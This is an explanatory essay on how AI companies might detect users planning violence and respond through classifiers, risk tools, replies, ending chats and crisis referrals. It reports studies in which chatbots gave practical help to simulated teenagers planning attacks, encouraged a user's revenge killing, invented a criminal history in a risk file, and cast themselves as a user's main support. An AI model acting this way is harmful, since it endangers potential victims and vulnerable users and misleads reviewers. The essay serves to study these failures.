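Telling a real threat from anger, fiction or curiosity is difficult even within one conversation. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its model's safety performance can degrade during long interactions. The task is harder across separate conversations, because the later one may contain nothing suspicious. OpenAI addressed this in May 2026 with "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for the task. The company says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern.

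In OpenAI's own tests, the changes improved safe responses in harm-to-others cases by 16% within long conversations and by 52% across several conversations. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 16% relative improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 58% or from 80% to 93%. The tests measured the model's replies to conversations designed to resemble dangerous ones, so they do not show whether it can identify real attackers. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more here, because an error in a summary could make an innocent question look sinister a week later.

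The problem is worse when someone uses several accounts, because a chat history normally belongs to an account, not a person. Someone who vents on one account and asks practical questions on another, or on a rival company's chatbot, leaves two records that may both look harmless. OpenAI says that when it bans a user, it also bans their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. It can do this only for accounts it can link to that person, and if they move to another company's chatbot, their history does not follow them. Conversely, when a family shares one account, a teenager's horror story and a father's question about a hunting rifle appear to come from the same person.

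*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) proposes a more ambitious system, which would track people's statements over time and alert analysts when someone seemed likely to become involved in extremism. Tracking could reveal a change that no single statement shows. But the longer a system tracks each person, the more chances there are for a false alarm.

### Why an accurate classifier is usually wrong

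Two numbers describe how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Neither gives the chance that a particular flagged person is dangerous. That is the positive predictive value, which also depends on the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

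Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has one billion users, of whom 1,000 will attempt an attack in the coming year. Its classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, which would be impressive for a task this vague. It flags 900 of the future attackers, but also 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 users, or about a million people. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users will attempt an attack.

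Human reviewers then read every flagged case. Suppose they keep 80% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 720 future attackers and about 10,000 other people, so the positive predictive value rises to 6.7%. The system has now missed 280 attackers, 100 at the first stage and 180 at the second. If each case took five minutes, the reviewers would need about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 people working full time for a year, which a large company could afford.

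The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Attackers still flagged after review | Others still flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 10,000 | 6.7% |
| Classifier sensitivity of 100%, not 90% | 800 | 10,000 | 7.4% |
| Classifier specificity of 99.99%, not 99.9% | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| Reviewers keep 5% of false flags, not 1% | 720 | 50,000 | 1.4% |
| 25 future attackers, not 1,000 | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

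Cutting false flags tenfold greatly raises the positive predictive value, while catching every attacker at the first stage hardly changes it. The last row is closer to the recorded American rate of about 23 offenders a year per billion people. That rate is an undercount, but 1,000 is still a generous assumption.

The example is also optimistic because it treats the reviewers' errors as independent of the classifier's, even though both work from much the same text. The million people wrongly flagged by the classifier will include some whose words do look alarming, so reviewers may struggle to dismiss 99% of the million.

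It also applies the 99.9% to users, but a real classifier is more likely to judge messages or conversations. If each user had 100 conversations in a year and the errors were independent, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would flag 9.5% of harmless users at least once, or about 95 million people. In practice the errors would cluster among certain users. A crime novelist might trigger dozens of flags and most people none, so fewer people would be flagged, but the same ones would be reviewed repeatedly.

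Laboratory results can mislead when threats make up a larger share of the test data than of real conversations. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, fine-tuned three open models and found that they outperformed older techniques such as counting words. They included datasets in which threatening texts were rare, but if only one text in a million were a real threat, a dataset with 100 true cases would need 100 million texts. Labelling a text life-threatening also does not record what its author went on to do.

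### How sure a company needs to be

A low positive predictive value does not mean that a company should ignore a flag. Whether it should act depends on what the action would achieve and what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is a true case, B the benefit of acting on a true case, and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

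p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging shows that a company should act when p exceeds C ÷ (B + C). For a group of flagged people, p is the positive predictive value.

In a supportive reply, the assistant asks what has happened and suggests someone to talk to. If the annoyance of receiving one unnecessarily counts as one unit of harm, and even a small chance of turning away a future attacker is worth 5,000 units because an attack is so terrible, then the threshold is 1 ÷ 5,001, or 0.02%. The first-stage classifier, at 0.09%, already exceeds it.

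A police visit is more likely to stop an attacker, so suppose it does 10,000 units of good when the threat is real. A mistaken visit might lead to an arrest, a lost job or an armed confrontation with a frightened man. If it does 1,000 units of harm on average, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 11,000, or 9.1%. The 6.7% after human review is below that, so the company should not send the police to everyone who remains after review, though it should still send the supportive reply to everyone the classifier flags.

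These valuations are as invented as the user numbers, and the second conclusion is easily reversed. If a visit to a true attacker were worth 20,000 units, the threshold would fall to 4.8% and the visits would be justified. People who disagree about whether companies should call the police can use the rule to identify what they need to argue over, chiefly how much harm a mistaken visit does and how often one would happen, but they can't use it to settle the question.

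The 6.7% is also an average. A user who has named a victim, a weapon and a date is far more likely to attack than one who wrote a single angry paragraph, so a company should apply the rule to each case individually. It should also compare each action with the next mildest one. If a conversation and a call to a counsellor would achieve most of what a police visit would, the visit adds little benefit and its threshold rises. When someone seems about to leave the house with a gun, the visit adds more benefit and its threshold falls, because nothing milder has time to work.

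People who are no danger to anyone else can still be desperate, and violent and suicidal statements often occur together. The calculation so far leaves this out by assuming that anyone who would not have attacked has nothing to gain. Suppose instead that one in ten of the wrongly flagged users is in distress and gains 20 units from a supportive reply, while the other nine lose one unit each. A mistaken reply then produces an average gain of 1.1 units, so replying would be worthwhile even if the classifier had not found a single attacker. One in ten is only a guess, and the argument works only if the reply helps those in distress. It does not apply well to a police visit, which could easily make a desperate person's situation worse.

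### What structured assessment can add

Threat assessors have tools meant to improve on an unaided guess about an individual. The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy developed one of the best known, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. Allely and Wicks reviewed the research on it in *The Feasibility and Utility of The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*.

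The tool has 18 items. Eight are warning behaviours that tend to appear shortly before an attack. They include "pathway" (researching, planning or preparing an attack), fixation on a person or cause, leakage, a burst of activity related to the target, and a belief that violence is the only option left. The other ten are characteristics that usually develop over a longer time, such as a personal grievance joined to moral outrage, thwarted career goals or a mental disorder. An assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown, without calculating a total score. A single warning behaviour calls for active management, which can include interviews with the person and his family, checks of records and a safety plan. A cluster of the longer-term characteristics, without any warning behaviour, calls only for monitoring.

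Some of the warning behaviours seem to separate attackers from other worrying people. A 2021 study by Böckler and colleagues, which Allely and Wicks describe, compared terrorist attackers with people convicted of non-violent Islamist offences such as producing propaganda. Pathway behaviour distinguished the attackers most clearly, which fits what Brown and colleagues found in extremists' posts.

A 2019 study by Meloy and colleagues found at least one warning behaviour in every attacker. But only 18% of the attackers had directly threatened the target or the police beforehand, while most of the non-attackers had. This difference may be partly because people often come to an assessor's attention by making a threat. The samples were small and the two groups were not matched. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the most explicit threat as the most dangerous.

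None of this shows that TRAP-18 can identify attackers in advance. Allely and Wicks found 17 papers up to November 2021, six of them case studies, and all applied the tool to past events. Coders who know that a man killed people may find warning signs more readily than they would have before the attack. Meloy co-authored ten of the papers. One independent study, by Brugh and colleagues in 2020, applied the tool to known jihadist lone actors, and three of them were rated as needing neither monitoring nor management. The coders in that study worked from public sources and marked 12 of the 18 items "unknown" more often than present or absent.

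A long chat history might show a company's reviewers a fixation, or a feeling that violence is the last resort, better than any newspaper could. It is less likely to contain a reliable criminal record or a brother's account of how the user has changed. TRAP-18 is also a poor filter for people who have already been flagged. If a statement of intent to kill counts as leakage once a reviewer reads it, almost everyone flagged for such a statement has one warning behaviour and qualifies for active management. The tool could help an investigator decide what to find out next, but it would not reduce 10,000 false positives to a manageable number. Allely and Wicks regard it as a way to manage risk, not to predict attacks.

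### Language models as judges of risk

A language model can apply TRAP-18 much faster than a person. In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues gave GPT-4o an anonymised 2,850-word case file and asked it to code all 18 items. They first supplied a teaching guide, because the model had listed some of the indicators wrongly without one. Two trained people each took two and a half to three hours to code the same file, while the model took less than two minutes.

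The two people and the model agreed on all eight warning behaviours, marking three present and five absent. They agreed less on the ten longer-term characteristics. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.58 between the two people, 0.62 between the model and the first person, and 0.23 between the model and the second. The first person agreed with each of the other two on eight of the ten items, so the model matched the first person's judgement about as closely as a trained colleague did.

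After the researchers reworded one confusing item, the model corrected its answer to that item but changed its answers to two others. In one of those, it recorded a history of criminal violence that neither person saw. An invented criminal history is a serious mistake in a file that might go to the police.

The study covered a single case, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Meloy, who earns income from TRAP-18, was a co-author. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so if the two people had misjudged the man, a model that agreed with them would have been equally wrong. Somebody had also already gathered the facts and written them up, whereas a reviewer at an AI company starts with a transcript in which the user may be lying, joking or inventing a character.

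Understanding such a transcript often requires knowing how a particular group talks. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) contrasts automated detection with the work of violence prevention professionals, who know a community's culture and have traditionally intervened in disputes in person. It argues that earlier research often overlooked models' limited ability to interpret offline context and socially nuanced language. The study gave models an adapted questionnaire of vignettes about violent behaviour and analysed the results by demographic group. This method can expose bias in how a model responds to conflict, but it does not measure how often a classifier wrongly flags members of each group.

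Anthropic's published tests leave a similar gap. Anthropic checks whether mentioning someone's race, gender or religion biases Claude's answers on topics such as jobs and healthcare. A model could pass that test and still misread a dialect in which people use violent words casually, or a religious user's language about martyrdom and holy war. A model or reviewer working in another language may also miss irony that is obvious in the original.

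Even a small difference in specificity between groups would do harm. If two groups each had 100 million harmless users, and a classifier had 99.9% specificity for the first and 99.8% for the second, it would wrongly flag 100,000 people in the first group and 200,000 in the second. Its overall accuracy would still look excellent, and reviewers unfamiliar with the second group's speech might not correct the imbalance.

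Companies could measure whether their systems wrongly flag some groups' language more than others' without waiting for any attacks. It is hard to estimate what share of real threats a system catches because real threats are so rare, but estimating how often it flags harmless text requires only harmless text, which is plentiful. A company could put the same jokes, stories and complaints into several dialects, languages and religious idioms, have its classifiers and reviewers assess them, and publish how many were flagged in each.

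## What the assistant says in reply

A supportive reply costs a company so little that it could send one to every user its classifier flags, provided that the reply does some good. Most of those users will get no other response, because the company escalates few flagged conversations. Published tests suggest that chatbots have often replied badly to people who talk about violence, and there is little direct evidence that even a good reply would change what a dangerous person does.

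### How chatbots have replied so far

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published the best-known test with CNN in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* adds that the prompts contained racist, antisemitic or misogynist cues, which gave some reason for suspicion. CCDH's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, lists the ten chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

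CCDH found that, on average, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped in every response, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time.

The 12% average overstates how often most of the chatbots discouraged the user, because Claude did so in 76% of its responses. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine averaged about 5%. My AI usually refused to help, but CCDH credits only Claude with trying to dissuade the user. A bare refusal keeps information from an attacker but gives him no reason to reconsider. Claude often added a crisis helpline to its refusals, so an assistant can evidently withhold the information and also give the user a reason to reconsider.

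Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading". Google said the test had used an older model. Gizmodo also found the test limited in scope and statistical rigour. But Ben Windeler and Mackenzie Rice, who are developing their own benchmark, credit CCDH with extensive expert validation and human annotation. The test shows how these products treated invented teenagers who had dropped heavy hints, but not how often real attackers get help.

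Google and OpenAI said they had introduced newer models since the test. In April 2026 a Mother Jones journalist simulated planning a mass shooting, and ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him practical advice before its safeguards took effect. That was one journalist's experience with one product, and nobody seems to have repeated the full ten-chatbot test on the models released since.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed 391,562 messages from the real chatbot conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Of the chats, 81% were with GPT-4o and 12% were with GPT-5. The researchers used another model to label the messages, then checked by hand every user message it had labelled suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts and 82 expressing violent thoughts about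 others.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3%, or 17% elsewhere in the paper |

The paper is inconsistent about the last figure. Its introduction and a chart give the rate at which chatbots encouraged violent thoughts as a third of cases, but the text of the results gives 17%. The lower number is close to the rate of discouragement, so it may be a mistake. Either way, the chatbots discouraged self-harm more than three times as often as they discouraged violence. One user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot proposed that he try to bring her back first, and told him to take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

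The researchers recruited these 19 people because something had gone wrong, so they are not typical users. The researchers did not check every label on the chatbots' replies, and in a sample covering all the categories, the labelling model agreed only moderately with human judges. The gap between replies about suicide and replies about violence is still large enough to take seriously. It may exist because companies have worked longer on suicide, which comes up far more often.

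Newer models do well on problems close to this one. *K-Bench* (2026) tested 33 base models from 14 providers on 200 simulated conversations involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. The leading models scored above 95 on a combined measure of how they handled risk. The weaker ones differed most in how well they explored the danger a person was in. However, the benchmark has no category for someone planning an attack, and simulated patients may be easier to deal with than real ones. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help.

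A benchmark under development should come closer. Windeler and Rice describe it in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* It is a joint project of Digital Public Square and the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online. The project team writes opening messages that a person vulnerable to radicalisation might send, and a panel of experts, including practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism, checks whether they are realistic. A simulated user then holds a long conversation with the chatbot, and human and AI judges score the chatbot's replies against a rubric, with the experts' scores as the standard. Windeler and Rice promised results later in 2026.

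The benchmark's main improvement is its long conversations, because a chatbot that refuses a blunt first request may still comply after an hour of sympathetic talk. But because its users are simulated, the benchmark will measure only what chatbots say, not whether a real user would have calmed down.

### Whether a conversation can change anyone

The most encouraging evidence that talking to an AI can change people's minds concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, compared with people who had chatted with the model about something else, and the effect lasted at least two months.

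The result has held up in later work. Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 955 people and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell about as much in that group as among people who knew they were talking to an AI, so the arguments seem to matter more than who people think is making them.

Neither experiment measured support for political violence. The nearest evidence comes from a study without chatbots, in which Mernyk and colleagues (2022) found that American partisans greatly overestimated how many of their opponents supported violence. A short factual correction reduced the partisans' own support for violence by about a third, and some of that effect lasted a month. An AI could presumably deliver the same correction, but the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and very few would ever have attacked anyone.

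These participants had agreed to take part in a study and had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas a man planning an attack may have spent months on a plan that gives him a sense of purpose. Facts can undermine a belief that a secret group controls the government, but they are less useful against a grievance that is partly true, such as that a manager humiliated him before firing him. The method therefore seems better suited to attackers driven by ideology than to those with a personal grievance, and to an early stage when someone is still collecting reasons.

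*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to the problem, because its participants had actually behaved badly and the researchers measured what they did afterwards instead of asking them what they believed. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers worked with the moderators of seven large communities on Reddit, a discussion site, and invited people whose comments had been removed and had also scored as toxic on an automated test. About 12% accepted, which gave 893 unpaid participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 553 conversations followed.

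Many of these conversations went surprisingly well. Some people admitted they had behaved badly, described their loneliness or asked how to do better. The chatbots stayed calm when users insulted them, and many of those users gave up.

Over the next four weeks, however, there was no statistically significant difference in behaviour between the people who had talked to a chatbot and the control group. The researchers compared the average toxicity of their comments, the share that were toxic, whether moderators removed any more of their comments and, for the later participants, whether Reddit suspended them. People who had reflected on their behaviour during the conversation did not improve noticeably more than people who had been hostile.

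There are several possible explanations. Some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, and others may have meant it but failed to follow through. Foote and colleagues also found that the people who had been most toxic beforehand were much more likely to have hostile conversations, so the pleasant conversations may have been mainly with people who rarely misbehaved and had little room to improve. The chatbots were crude by current standards, and half of the conversations had three or fewer messages from each side.

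The experiment gives a company good reason not to trust a user's remorse. If a man who has described a plan to attack his workplace tells the assistant that he feels better and has dropped the idea, the reviewers should not close the case on that alone. The result is also discouraging because the users who most needed to change were the hardest to talk to. But it does not prove that talking is useless, since an insult on Reddit and a planned killing have different causes, and the experiment could have missed a small effect.

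A direct trial would be difficult but perhaps possible. In the earlier worked example, about 0.09% of the users flagged by a classifier would go on to attempt an attack. If a better reply halved that rate, a trial would need roughly 52,000 flagged users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A service with a billion users could find that many, but it would not reliably learn who had attacked someone, and it would have to call the police about the most alarming users in both groups. A more realistic trial would measure whether people kept talking about violence or contacted someone who could help. However, the Reddit experiment shows that an encouraging conversation can be a poor predictor of what someone does next.

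### What a good reply might contain

Without such trials, the best guide is how people talk to someone who may be dangerous. A threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that young mass shooters in particular are often highly ambivalent about killing others and themselves. He recommended asking what is wrong, showing care and, at the right moment, urging the person to tell an adult about the thoughts. He would also say plainly that shooting people is a bad idea and that help is available. He saw nothing in ChatGPT's replies to the journalist that addressed this ambivalence, and knew of no evidence that chatbots could currently respond adequately.

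His advice starts with acknowledging distress, as police negotiators do with hostage-takers. In the model the FBI popularized, a negotiator listens and shows that he has understood before he tries to influence the person. The support for this comes mostly from long experience, since nobody can run a randomized trial during real hostage-takings. The Reddit experiment offers some indirect support. The early chatbots asked people to explain the comment that moderators had removed, and 29% of the conversations turned hostile. The later ones had a more casual tone and began with a broader question about online behaviour, and only 11% of their conversations turned hostile.

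An assistant can acknowledge a feeling without agreeing with the grievance behind it. For example, it can tell a man that being fired in front of his colleagues sounds humiliating without agreeing that his colleagues deserve to suffer for it. This is difficult for chatbots because they tend to agree with their users. In the chat-log study, the chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind violent thoughts fairly often but rarely went on to discourage the violence.

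*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested whether six AI systems would help justify abuse. The researchers asked each system 1,600 times to write a message in which a man defends acts such as tracking a woman or threatening her online. Four systems refused less than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them, but in matched pairs of requests they complied several times more often when the victim was a wife or partner than when she was a stranger or acquaintance. The researchers chose those pairs partly from scenarios in which the systems had already failed, so the size of the difference does not apply to ordinary use. The study covers justifying abuse, not planning an attack, but it suggests that a model may be more likely to support a man when he is angry with someone close to him.

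Asking people about suicide does not appear to plant the idea. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts. Researchers have studied questions about violence less. The chat-log paper cites work suggesting that patients can benefit from talking about thoughts of harming others, but warns that dwelling on violent fantasies may do no good or make matters worse. An assistant should therefore ask whether the user is thinking of hurting someone, whether he has decided to, and what has stopped him so far, but should not ask him to imagine the attack.

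The wording of the question matters too. The Reddit chatbots that provoked the most hostility began by asking people why they had written something, which invites them to defend themselves. "Are you thinking about hurting someone?" is just as direct but does not require the user to justify anything. A truthful answer could send the conversation to a reviewer and then to the police, so an assistant that asks as if in confidence would be misleading the user.

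The evidence that delay helps is also stronger for suicide than for attacks. Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said they had first thought of that attempt ten minutes or less before making it. A short delay could save many such people. Most lone attackers plan for much longer, so delaying one by an evening may achieve nothing by itself. It could still help if he is ambivalent or if someone else uses the time to reach him. An assistant can ask him to wait until he has slept, to move away from any weapon, or to call a particular friend before doing anything else. A long chat about the attack doesn't serve the same purpose, because he may leave it with a better plan.

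That leaves withholding practical help, which companies have worked on most. Experience with suicide suggests that small obstacles can matter, even though a determined attacker can find the same information in a library or through a search engine. When Britain replaced poisonous coal gas with natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s, suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third, because many people did not switch to another method. Information is harder to remove than gas, but the threat assessors interviewed by Mother Jones thought that chatbots make the move from violent thoughts to action far easier than ordinary internet use does. If they are right, removing that extra ease is worthwhile.

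OpenAI is extending this approach to people who have shown no sign of violent intent. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It will also refuse teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looks harmless. People can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs. The rule on past attacks treats everyone the same, so ChatGPT doesn't have to guess who is lying. Historians, reporters and curious teenagers will lose some useful answers, but nobody has to examine their past conversations to apply the rule.

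When recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will become more cautious about information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny. This restriction is more targeted, but it does nothing to comfort or dissuade the user unless the model explains the refusal and asks what is going on.

### Whether to end the chat

The same OpenAI announcement, made on 30 October 2026, covers more than withholding information. Constantin describes a plan to let ChatGPT end conversations that dwell on violence and to temporarily pause accounts where this keeps happening. The company said the changes would begin rolling out within weeks and that it was working with experts in mental health and violence prevention. It is also working on alerts to parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. Canada has proposed legally requiring companies to interrupt some chats.

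Because a model can already refuse practical help and keep talking, ending the chat adds something only if the talking itself does harm. It probably does sometimes, since a man who spends hours a day going over his grievance with an agreeable listener may become more certain of it with every reply. Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer, so the model may be least reliable when he is most absorbed. In the chat-log study, conversations tended to last much longer after the chatbot had expressed romantic interest or claimed to be sentient. That is only a correlation, but it is consistent with some conversations keeping people in a state that is bad for them. Ending the chat also makes it clear to him that he has crossed a line, which a polite refusal followed by more conversation may not.

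The objection to ending the conversation is that the user may be in crisis. If many attackers talk beforehand because they want help, an assistant that stops responding when a man mentions killing people abandons him just when he is ready to talk. He may conclude that he should not have told anyone. Cutting him off also may not stop him. Security Management reports that the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first, and kept talking to the chatbot before the attack.

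Keeping the chat open does not guarantee safety either. One person in the chat-log study had come to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that its employees had to die. That person died by suicide while still messaging the chatbot.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, but instructed them not to use it when a user might be at imminent risk of harming himself or others. Anthropic was solving a different problem from OpenAI, since it introduced the feature mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of its models. But its instruction is the opposite of OpenAI's plan on whether to leave a dangerous person without a reply.

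The assistant could stop discussing the grievance and the attack but still answer if the user says he is frightened, wants to talk to someone or needs a number to call. A paused account could keep this limited chat available. The user would lose an agreeable listener but could still get a reply if he changed his mind at any hour. This would also do less harm to the many users flagged by mistake, since a novelist would lose only help with a scene and a desperate person could still ask for help. The drawback is that some users would learn to claim distress to restart the conversation, so the model would need to keep refusing to discuss the attack.

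If OpenAI does end chats outright, a notice that the user has broken the rules would treat him as an offender. He may be one, but a message that says the assistant is worried, asks him to contact a named service or a friend, and tells him how to come back would serve both the ambivalent attacker and the wrongly flagged user better. OpenAI could compare the two messages by assigning them at random and checking how many people return to the same subject. The October announcement does not give the number of chats ended or accounts paused, or define the warning signs, as Bot Mutiny points out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the feature mostly interrupts a small number of people with dangerous fixations or a much larger number who are having a bad evening.

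## Passing a user to a crisis line or counsellor

For a referral to help, the assistant has to notice that something is wrong and offer a service, the user has to accept and contact it, and someone who knows what to do has to answer. Ideally, someone also checks on the user later. People drop out at every step, and nearly all the evidence on how many do comes from suicide prevention, because crisis lines were developed mainly to prevent suicide.

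### From a displayed number to a call

Chatbots now reliably recommend outside help, at least when the danger is suicide. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help, and it almost always named a particular service.

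The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user declined. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the recommendation after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. The researchers tested two versions each of five chatbots, and the newer version stopped sooner in every case.

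Looking after someone takes more than repeating a phone number. When a simulated user refused outside help, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about his safety in only 2% of its replies, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of them. Claude also recommended outside help again in 76% of its conversations after the user had changed the subject. Across all the chatbots, only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping him from seeking it. Chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which would make it easier for someone to confide in a chatbot instead of a person. The simulated user had no history and used the same ten refusals each time, and the researchers reached the models through a programming interface, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

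People who are pointed to a crisis service often don't use it. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline offers an anonymous online test of how severe a person's suicidal thoughts are, and about 3,800 people finish it each month. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, even though they were already on its website. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* tested a chatbot designed to encourage people to use crisis services, and even fewer did. Nobody reported using one in the follow-up survey, and daily surveys recorded only three uses. The most common reasons for not using one were that people didn't think it would help (46%) and that they had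 handled the problem on their own (42%).

Two randomized trials tested whether answering people's worries makes them more likely to accept a referral. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports one of them, run on Koko, an app whose users help each other with stressful situations. Classifiers and moderators identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of services. Only 21.8% of those asked said they were very likely to use one. Reluctant people in the treatment group could then choose from a menu of common worries and read a short answer to each. When the researchers followed up, typically about 11 hours later, use of crisis services was 23% higher in the treatment group.

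That result is encouraging, but only 41% of the participants answered the follow-up questions, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko. Among people who had told the app they were not in crisis at all, 41% of those who answered said they had since used a crisis service. This is so far above the Dutch figure that the people who answered were probably unusual.

Van der Burgt and colleagues tested the same idea on 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not already very likely to call. One group read a message tailored to their reason for not calling, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The other read general advice. Of those who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second pressed the link to the helpline, so tailoring the message had no detectable effect on whether people pressed it.

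Both groups pressed the link much more often than ordinary visitors open the contact page. At the end of the trial, each person had to choose between a helpline button and an exit button, and that requirement may have affected the result more than anything in the message. The participants had also volunteered for a study, and pressing a link doesn't mean they went on to talk to anyone. Still, a company could easily test a button that opens a chat with a counsellor against the usual phone number.

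The trial also recorded why people held back. The most common reason, given by 27%, was that they didn't think their problems were serious enough. Another 19% were scared to talk about their feelings, and 11% feared that people would find out. An assistant could ask about these worries and answer them in the same conversation. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots almost never do this.

Some people may prefer the chatbot. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed 53 people who had used conversational AI in a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to contact one, compared with 60% for a chatbot. The survey exaggerates the preference because it recruited only AI users, but AI users are the people an assistant would be trying to pass to a helpline.

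Other users do accept a referral. In October 2026, the Irish youth organisation Spunout said that chatbots were referring more young people to its messaging service (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). These young people arrived in greater distress than others who contacted the service and took longer to calm down. If companies improve the hand-off, helplines will need more staff.

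### What happens during a call

Callers to crisis lines usually feel better by the end of the call. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies. In one, raters listened to 100 recorded calls to an Australian children's helpline and found that callers' suicidal thoughts decreased and their mental state improved during the call, although 14% of the callers were still suicidal when it ended. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more recent work and found the same short-term improvement after both phone calls and text conversations.

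It is much harder to show that the call caused the improvement. Most of the studies had no control group, and people tend to call when they feel at their worst, so many would have felt somewhat better an hour later without talking to anyone. Hoffberg and colleagues rated 80% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because many left out the callers in greatest danger. Only two were randomized trials, and about half measured nothing after the call.

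The stronger of the two trials introduced ASIST, a suicide intervention course, at different American crisis centres at different times. Researchers listened to 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller became less suicidal during the call were 1.74 times as high with a counsellor who had taken the course as with one who had not. This suggests that the counsellor's skill matters, but it does not show what would have happened if nobody had answered.

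Human counsellors also make serious mistakes. In a study of 1,431 American calls from 2003 and 2004, the people answering never asked half of the callers about suicidal thoughts, and in four cases they told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. Training has presumably improved since then, but quality varied a good deal between centres, so a company should check how good a service is before sending users to it.

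Few studies followed callers for long. Spahn and colleagues describe one in which 550 people received follow-up calls after contacting the American line, and 79% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. This figure relies on what people said about a service that had been kind to them, and the study had no comparison group. In another study, only 44% of suicidal or distressed callers whom counsellors had referred to mental health care went on to use it. Money and attitudes to treatment were among the main obstacles.

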